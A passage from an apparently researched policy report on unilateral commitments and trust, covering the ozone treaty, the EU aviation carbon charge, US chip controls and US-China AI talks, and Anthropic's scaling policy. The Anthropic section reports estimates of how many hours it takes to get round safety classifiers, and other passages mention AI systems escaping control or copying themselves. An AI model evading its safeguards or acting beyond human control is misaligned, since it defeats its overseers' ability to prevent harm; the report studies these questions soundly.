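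They were wrong about the secret, since DeSombre finds that all the evidence suggests DuPont really had stopped its research. But they were right that DuPont expected to gain, which made it hard for the company to prove its good faith. European governments also had commercial motives. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalled finding an official EC negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. A US trade negotiator interviewed by ADST, which collects diplomats' oral histories, remembered a similar clash over definitions. The Europeans, who were large exporters, wanted to limit only what each country produced, while a rival proposal would have counted production plus imports minus exports.

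By November 1986 the United States had changed its position in a way that should have reduced the suspicion. It now proposed freezing emissions of the main ozone-depleting chemicals and then cutting them in stages, aiming to eliminate them eventually. Unlike another round of aerosol cuts, this would cost American companies money too. The State Department told President Reagan that without a treaty the EPA would have to regulate alone, and he backed the proposal over the objections of some of his officials.

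In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The Europeans had reasons to sign even if they doubted American motives. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, the US Congress had been drafting its own trade restrictions, and the big European producers could expect to sell substitutes as well.

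Six months later, in March 1988, an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced on its own that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its vice-president for external affairs wanted to announce first because he thought rivals would otherwise get the credit. A manager at Imperial Chemical Industries, the main British producer, played down the decision, saying it had been coming for some time, while some of DuPont's customers worried about supplies for equipment they already owned. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont risked much less by going first than American producers had in 1978, because a treaty now bound its competitors too.

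### How an early cut can weaken a negotiator

The slow start to the ozone talks resembles the loss of bargaining power that the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel (1991) analysed in *Global environmental problems*. In an invented example that shows how this loss arises, two countries each emit 10 units of a pollutant. Each unit cut costs the country that cuts it 3 and gives both countries a benefit of 2. A country acting alone therefore loses 1 on every unit it cuts, while the other gains 2. If both cut all 10, each pays 30 and gets benefits of 40, leaving each better off by 10.

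Now suppose one country, the leader, cuts 6 units before the talks and will keep those cuts whatever happens. This leaves the leader down 6 and the follower up 12. The leader has only 4 units left to offer, which are worth 8 to the follower. Since the follower loses 1 on balance for each unit it cuts, it will not agree to cut more than 8. The actual number depends on the bargaining. Under a standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, the deal maximizes the product of the two countries' gains from agreement, so the follower cuts 5.

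| | No early cut | Leader cuts 6 units first |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff if talks fail | 0 | −6 |
| Follower's payoff if talks fail | 0 | 12 |
| Leader's total cut with a treaty | 10 | 10 |
| Follower's cut with a treaty | 10 | 5 |
| Leader's payoff with a treaty | 10 | 0 |
| Follower's payoff with a treaty | 10 | 15 |
| Pollution left | 0 | 5 |

The follower cuts less because it already has most of the benefit it would have made cuts to get. Distrust is not a cause, since both countries know each other's payoffs and keep the treaty.

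The example depends on the leader keeping its early cut even if the talks fail. If the leader could credibly threaten to reverse the cut, the follower could not count on benefiting from it without a treaty, and the full treaty would be possible again. The example also assumes that the countries cannot pay each other. If they could, the leader would gain by paying the follower to cut its last 5 units. With these numbers, an early cut of only 1 or 2 units would have left the treaty unchanged. Finally, the countries bargain only once, with fixed costs and benefits. Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, points out that Hoel's framework is static.

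The model fits the ozone talks of 1983 to 1985 fairly well. The United States had already given up aerosols, so it had little to offer in return for a European cut in the same product. By 1987 both sides' payoffs had changed. The United States could offer cuts in refrigerants, foams and solvents, companies on both sides could hope to profit from substitutes, and the threat of trade restrictions made a breakdown in the talks worse for Europe.

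### A charge on the whole flight

International aviation had no comparable treaty. Since 1997 governments had left its emissions to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, which had not set a binding limit. In 2008 the EU adopted a law to bring airlines into its Emissions Trading System from January 1, 2012. Companies in the system must hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The law capped aviation emissions at 95 percent of their 2004–06 level, and airlines were to receive 85 percent of their permits free, with the first settlement due in April 2013, according to International Tax Review's *Why the EU remains defiant as global opposition to ETS intensifies* (2012).

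An airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for the entire journey, most of it far outside European airspace. In 2009 several American airlines sued, arguing that the law violated the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The European Court of Justice ruled against them in December 2011, reasoning that the EU could set conditions for airlines that chose to use its airports.

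Winning in its own court did not help the EU much abroad. FIIA's *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* records a 2011 joint statement in which China and Russia said that the measure "violates sovereignty of other states" and required the agreement of everyone concerned. That year Brazil, South Africa, India and China also jointly objected to what they called a carbon tax. So governments were disputing the EU's right to decide for them, whatever they thought of its concern for the climate.

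In early February 2012, China's aviation authority barred Chinese airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without government approval, so a Chinese airline that obeyed the EU could be breaking the law at home. Later that month, 23 countries, including the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan and Saudi Arabia, met in Moscow and called on the EU to stop applying the law to foreign airlines, according to IISD's *Moscow meeting adopts declaration on inclusion of international civil aviation* (2012). Their declaration listed ways to retaliate, such as charging European airlines in return. Russia was also considering limits on European flights over Siberia, according to Oliphant's *Trade War Over EU Airport Fees Averted* (2012).

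The cost seems too small to explain so much anger. Sandbag, a group that campaigns on carbon markets, calculated in *Aviation and the EU ETS* (2016) that the scheme cost the Irish airline Ryanair 0.13 euros per passenger in 2012. Ryanair added 0.25 euros to its fares and kept the difference. Long flights would have cost more, but Sandbag found that a few foreign airlines, including Korean Air and FedEx, complied with the law in its original form. Their home countries, South Korea and the United States, had both taken part in the Moscow meeting.

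The airline case differed from the aerosol case partly because foreign airlines had governments that could fight the EU for them. American chemical makers could not escape an American law, so once they expected a stricter one, their best hope was to have it apply to their competitors too.

### The suspension and the 2016 scheme

On November 12, 2012, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to "stop the clock" by not enforcing the charge on flights to and from other continents for a year, to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. Flights within Europe stayed in the system. Two weeks later, President Obama signed a law that let the US transportation secretary forbid American airlines to take part. He signed it too late to cause the suspension, but the Senate had passed the bill in September, so the EU could already expect it.

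The EU required any ICAO deal to cut emissions at least as much as the EU's own system, treat all airlines alike, and include targets and measures for ICAO's members. The Moscow Times (2012) wrote that the timing suggested the EU had extracted assurances from other countries before backing down.

In 2013 ICAO's assembly resolved to design a global scheme, and in October 2016 it adopted one, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. They need credits only for emissions above a baseline, now 85 percent of the 2019 level, rather than a permit for every ton. States take part voluntarily until the end of 2026, and most must join from 2027.

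The European threat may have produced this agreement. ICAO had gone fifteen years without a binding measure, but within a year of the suspension it resolved to create one. The EU had not repealed its law, so the charge could return. The countries that met in Moscow had also told the EU to work through ICAO, which made it awkward for them to refuse an agreement there. However, ICAO had already endorsed a goal of no growth in emissions after 2020 at its 2010 assembly, before the EU had charged anyone. The EU had passed its law two years before that assembly, though, so the threat may already have influenced ICAO.

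The other reading is that the backlash weakened the result. The EU suspended its charge before it had a binding agreement, and CORSIA falls well short of the first of the EU's three conditions. CORSIA covers only emissions above a baseline and lets airlines offset them, so it does not cap aviation emissions the way the EU's system does. Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* (2026) notes that airlines under the EU system would still face higher costs than those under CORSIA alone.

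These readings are compatible. The threat probably got governments to agree on a scheme sooner, because little else had got ICAO to act in all that time. It gave the EU much less influence over the scheme's contents than over its timing, since opponents had shown that they could make the charge too expensive to keep. Those opponents objected to having no say. Doubts about whether the EU would do its own share had little to do with their reaction, because European airlines were paying too.

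### The dispute returns

EU law required the Commission to assess by July 2026 whether CORSIA was strong enough, and to propose extending the EU system if it was not. On July 17, 2026, the Commission proposed charging for flights leaving Europe starting in 2029, but only for those to airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026), the proposal would cover flights to Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the main hubs of the United Arab Emirates, but not commercial flights to the United States, China, India, Japan or Brazil.

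Officials told the Financial Times that the Commission had first planned to include every departing flight. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026) reports that the Commission's transport, industry and trade departments resisted, partly because they feared retaliation. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that about 47 percent of European aviation emissions would remain outside the system.

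This narrower plan still met the old objection, which the 2016 agreement had made easier to raise. ICAO said the same day that the plan would undermine "the only globally harmonized measure" on international aviation emissions, according to *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (Lecca, 2026). Asia-Pacific airlines welcomed the exemption for long flights but warned against a precedent for "fragmented, extraterritorial climate measures", according to TTR Weekly's *AAPA statement on emissions trading system* (2026). Airlines have an interest in the cheaper scheme, so their warning is weak evidence of how far governments trust the EU. The exemptions are better evidence, because several of the largest countries that threatened retaliation in 2012 would be spared in 2029, and governments deciding how to respond to the next European rule will have noticed.

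## US chip export controls and AI talks with China, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, and it has tightened these export controls several times since. The controls put a much heavier burden on foreigners than the EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for carbon they emitted far outside Europe. Over the same years the US and Chinese governments began to talk about the dangers of AI, first in Geneva in 2024 and then at three meetings between their presidents in 2026. If a rule aimed at a rival ruins the chances of cooperating with that rival, the damage should be visible in these talks.

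### What the 2022 rules restricted

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China any chip that passed a threshold of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, now needed a licence to sell its A100 or its newer H100 there. The rules also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so Chinese companies could not avoid them by ordering equivalents from Taiwan. Other parts restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

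Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections that stayed under the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The US government restricted both chips in October 2023. Japan and the Netherlands, home to other leading makers of chipmaking equipment, adopted their own restrictions that year after American pressure.

The Commerce Department said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like these.

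### Whether the controls are a safety measure

A unilateral safety action is meant to reduce a shared danger, but the official reasons for the controls concern harm that China might do to others. The risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control, which would threaten Chinese people as much as Americans, played no real part in the 2022 argument for the controls.

American officials have since moved closer to a safety argument. On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

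The conditions under which Washington relaxes its chip controls help show whether they are a safety measure or a competitive one. A government worried mainly about safety might allow more chip sales to Chinese companies that tested their models properly. The Trump administration instead let Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and that December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that in November 2026 Trump suggested China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. None of these decisions depended on how carefully Chinese companies develop AI. The controls are therefore better described as a security and trade measure that might also make AI safer.

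### The case that they buy time and leverage

A developer that is twelve months ahead can spend six of them testing a new model and still release it first. If it is only three months ahead, spending six months on tests would give the lead to a rival that may have skipped them. By this argument, fewer chips in China would give American developers a longer lead and more time to be cautious.

The controls seem to slow Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

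But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of that time for safety. In September 2026, as Chinese President Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, so by his own estimate the country had time for more caution, but he did not intend to use it.

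The controls also give Washington something to bargain with, because it can offer to lift them. This differs from Hoel's pollution model, in which the country that cuts first gives away its best concession before the talks begin. Washington could, for example, allow more chip sales to Chinese companies that admitted inspectors, and stop deliveries if they broke the agreement. So far, the United States has publicly traded chips for revenue but not for a commitment on safety.

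Washington may not have this leverage for long. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese orders for it were scarce. Alibaba is training the next version of its flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would still give Washington time to make an offer.

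### How China read the controls

The day after the 2022 rules came out, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December, and in March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of trying to contain and suppress China. The tone has hardly changed since. On December 1, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" and said he thought the Chinese understood this, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned Washington against creating a "technological iron curtain".

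Chinese officials were already suspicious of the United States before 2022. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, and China had set up a state fund in 2014 to build its own chip industry. The controls confirmed the suspicions of many of these officials, but cannot explain all of the distrust that followed.

A more specific worry is that the controls led Chinese officials to see American talk of AI safety as a cover for holding China back. There is little direct evidence that they did, since their public complaints are mostly about American dominance and the overuse of "national security" as a justification. Washington had not defended the 2022 rules on AI safety grounds, so the officials would have had to make the connection themselves. They could easily have done so, because the government that wanted to discuss AI's dangers with them was also limiting how much AI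 they could build.

Bayes' rule gives some reason to doubt that the controls alone greatly reduced Beijing's trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this trust starts at 30 percent, meaning that 30 of 100 possible American governments would hold back on AI if China did too. Even a trustworthy government might restrict chips because it worried about the Chinese military. If 24 of the 30 trustworthy governments and 63 of the 70 others would do so, the controls lower trust only to 24 out of 87, or about 28 percent. Refusing to slow down at home is stronger evidence. If 6 of those 24 governments and 57 of the 63 would also publicly rule out slowing down, trust falls to 6 out of a new total of 63, or just under 10 percent.

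Chinese officials may have discounted Trump's remark, since he made it to reporters at home. But the example shows a weakness that the chip controls share with the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5. Both restricted what others could do with AI without restricting the party that imposed them.

Relaxing the controls did not obviously restore trust either. In July 2025 the US government said Nvidia could resume selling its H20 chip to China. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Fear of spying may not have been their main reason, since they also wanted customers for China's own chipmakers.

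### Talks and restrictions side by side

The two governments have often restricted each other's technology and discussed AI within weeks of each other, and sometimes on the same day.

| | Restrictions and accusations | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | US tightens the chip controls (October 17) | Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI (November 15) |
| May 2024 | US announces higher tariffs on Chinese chips and other goods (May 14) | Officials meet in Geneva (May 14) |
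| November–December 2024 | US restricts advanced memory chips (December 2); China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 3) | Biden and Xi issue statement on human control of nuclear weapons (November 16) |
| Spring 2026 | US accuses Chinese entities of stealing AI technology; China blocks Meta from buying an AI product | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to launch an AI dialogue (May) |
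| September–October 2026 | China drafts controls on 23 AI technologies (October 16) | First session of the dialogue; state visit sets up an incident channel (September) |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips (November 19) | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen (November 19) |

At the first official meeting, in Geneva, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, so the chip dispute was part of the talks. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for a second meeting.

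That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either country, since neither had announced any plan to let a computer decide, and they set up no way to check compliance. That may be why the statement remained in place after each country imposed new restrictions on the other within three weeks.

Little more happened in the talks until 2026. The export controls may have contributed to the gap, but so did a change of US president and the 2025 trade war, when American tariffs on Chinese goods temporarily rose above 100 percent.

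China has broken off talks with the United States when angry enough, but it has not publicly done so over chip export controls. It cancelled several military meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### The Beijing summit and the state visit

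When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the dialogue would aim in particular to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had recently given both governments reason to worry about such models. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested the talks would go better if officials discussed chips in separate meetings.

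The governments only partly separated the subjects. They held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. The same officials were discussing AI accidents and bargaining over tariffs. This gave AI the attention of powerful people, but also made it easier for either side to delay the AI talks to win concessions on trade.

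During Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, he and Trump endorsed the dialogue, scheduled another session for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these AI measures as one item, alongside others such as the loan of two pandas to Atlanta. The White House announced the same measures but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

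Bessent suggested that the two governments might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not explain which incidents would call for a warning or what a warning would contain. Without such terms, a government that did not report an accident could say it had never promised to report that kind of accident.

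Trump ruled out slowing AI development and told reporters that a country in the lead should not open up its AI to others. "They want to stop our progress," he added, without making clear whether he meant China or the Americans calling for a slowdown. If he meant China, his suspicion was much like Beijing's own suspicion that Washington wants to stop Chinese progress.

The Chinese government was more positive about the talks, at least in public. On September 28 Guo said that China was willing to continue them but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This is an easy position for the country that is behind, since many UN members resent being left out of decisions about AI, and a UN process would probably not favour the leading country.

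### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that developers had already made public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

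Parts of the draft fit a safety measure better than the American chip rules do. Gulf News describes the targets as tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking, which could endanger people anywhere. A company that offers such a tool only through its website can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which it cannot do once it has handed over the model itself. But the draft exempts models that anyone can already download, and attackers can use those too. It would also help keep valuable technology in China. American officials have as much reason to doubt the draft's purpose as Chinese officials had to doubt the purpose of the chip rules in 2022.

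The draft may have been partly a response to the earlier American restrictions, but it was not a response to the next one, which came a month later.

### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On November 16, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule was meant to stop data centres in those five countries from supplying computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China.

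Before the rule was announced, Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, was suspected of diverting restricted chips to China, and Treasury and Commerce officials had been arguing over how far to restrict sales. Asked about the officials' disagreement on the day of the announcement, Trump said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

China's commerce ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction and threatened countermeasures. India TV's *China hits back at US over warning to American firms* reports that Beijing called the restrictions "economic coercion". Washington had also just signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

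Trump and Xi met anyway. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account did not mention chips.

Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but Xinhua's account does not mention this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the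 United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He may see no contradiction, since two countries can agree on limits without a global regulator. But the Chinese had heard him reject restraint in September and could reasonably wait to see what he meant.

### The dialogue due in November

Bessent had said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to use the next session to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have gone beyond September's agreement to exchange views and report incidents.

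UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that the two sides had confirmed November 27 as the date for their AI dialogue and were again preparing for it through their trade consultations. By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place or explained why it had not. They may have met quietly or let the date pass.

Other talks went ahead after the new rule. American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on November 23 and 24, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Their militaries met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, part of a series that China had interrupted in 2022 over Taiwan. If the AI session was the only one delayed, plausible reasons would include anger over chips and both governments' preparations for a fourth meeting between the presidents,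 in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether the controls made the talks shallower

The US and Chinese governments had no official AI dialogue before the export controls of October 2022, and they started one afterward. This is good evidence against the strongest claim about the controls, that they destroyed the trust the two governments needed to discuss AI at all.

But attending a meeting takes little trust. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best option, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If so, the controls gave Beijing a reason to keep talking. Former American officials argue that AI talks also benefit the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue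 serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Each side would therefore have had something to gain from talking even if it expected the other to break every promise.

Governments that talk for these reasons are likely to agree to measures that involve little sacrifice, and so far they have. The incident channel does not require any company to change its practices. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls it a good first step but notes that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

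It is harder to say whether they would have got that far without the controls. The Chinese delegation would have had one less grievance in Geneva, and the two sides might have met again sooner. But in 2026 Trump said he wasn't going deeper because the United States was ahead and had no wish to slow down or share. He would probably have said the same without the controls, so long as American companies were leading. Their lead might have been smaller, but that could have made Washington either more or less willing to cooperate. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two nearly level states may both prefer a joint pause or may both race, depending on how much they fear a catastrophe.

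Neither government has publicly described a safety proposal that China rejected because of the chip controls. Such a rejection would be clearer evidence that the controls did harm. They have probably made Chinese officials more suspicious and taken up some of the time for discussing safety, but the American refusal to accept limits looks like the bigger obstacle to a serious agreement.

### What rivals could still work on

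*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Scott Singer and colleagues, looks for safety research that rivals can share without harming themselves. It considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other, and concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable.

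The incident channel could become a shared protocol if the governments agreed on what to report and how quickly. Part of Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could become one too. Officials would reveal little by explaining how long they test a model, who tests it and what result would stop a release. Sharing the tests themselves is riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain some of the knowledge that person would need.

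Verification would matter most for a later agreement to slow down, because each side would need to know that the other had done so. Researchers can work on verification before their governments want such an agreement, as American scientists did when they took seismometers to Kazakhstan while the Reagan administration was still testing nuclear weapons. One approach is to build features into chips that reveal where they are or what they are doing. The chip controls have made this harder, because American lawmakers want location tracking to catch smugglers, and the Chinese regulator has already treated the idea as a reason to distrust the H20. For such features to verify a joint agreement, Chinese engineers will have to be able to examine them, and probably help design them.

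## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work on more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without ever having paused under it, arguing that it made no sense for one company to keep such a promise while others raced ahead. Much of the debate that followed was about whether to trust future promises from Anthropic or any other AI company.

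### What Anthropic promised

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone could cause a catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic put off defining level 4 and above until later.

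Each level required its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so well that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a government could do so only at great expense. Before releasing the model, it would have to show that experts trying to misuse it could not get significant help with a catastrophic attack.

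Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever it had increased the effective computing power behind a model fourfold. It set the tests to give a warning while a model was still some way short of those abilities. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

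The pledge was conditional on Anthropic's own models and safeguards rather than its rivals' behaviour. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not treat a model as safer merely because other companies' models were just as dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

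Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. But Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and it said in its announcement that it hoped to provide "useful inspiration" to policymakers and other companies.

### How the terms loosened

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the pledge but added a much wider exception in a footnote. The exception applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own, on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger. In return, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the exception made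 all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

Anthropic also changed other terms, according to the revision list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and allowed itself six months between evaluations instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 safeguards, it decided that these safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated thieves on its own staff. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a change fixed a flaw in the policy or weakened it.

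| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards fall behind** | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and publishes its reasoning |
| **If rivals go ahead without safeguards** | It loosens its rules only in an extreme emergency | It may lower its safeguards if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | It keeps its existing safeguards but need not add the stronger ones |

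### What the policy achieved

When Anthropic replaced the policy, it said the policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and helped shape early AI laws (Anthropic, 2026).

The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the original idea before he joined the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the classifiers needed help from many busy departments with other priorities. He thinks the departments would not have managed it without something very like the policy.

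People disagree about how well the classifiers work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated in reply to Karnofsky that a determined person could get round the defences of practically any model in about ten hours. But his example involved chemical weapons, which Anthropic's safeguards did not yet cover. A researcher who had tested the biological safeguards said bypassing them took more like 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw. The policy therefore seems to have produced safeguards that are difficult but not impossible to bypass.

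By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers all require large developers to publish such a framework. Anthropic's example probably helped, but others also promoted the idea. ARC Evals did so before Anthropic adopted it, the British government advocated it in 2023, and many companies agreed to write such policies in an international pledge made in Seoul in 2024.

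Rivals also copied the easier part of the policy. Writing a framework takes some staff time, while stopping work on a new model could lose a company its place in the market. Karnofsky acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring a pause. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee who defends version 3.0, says that other companies' uptake was "somewhat limited" in substance. The policy succeeded in getting other companies to write frameworks but was much less successful in getting them to reciprocate with restraint.

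### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic removed the pledge to pause but promised to keep its existing level 3 safeguards whatever its rivals did. It also turned many of the stronger safeguards it had planned for more dangerous models into recommendations for the whole industry. These included security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model.

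Anthropic replaced the pledge mainly with promises to publish information. Every three to six months, it would publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that posed significant additional risks, explaining why it thought the benefits justified the danger. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grade itself against the goals in it, though it said these were not hard commitments. Outside experts would have to review a Risk Report only if it covered a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic had cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

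In an appendix, Anthropic described how it would respond to competitors. If it was about to build a model that powerful and had clear evidence that nobody else was close, it would delay until it could make a strong case that the model was safe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the danger, it would match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. If a competitor introduced a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it would make a significant effort to catch up but would not necessarily delay.

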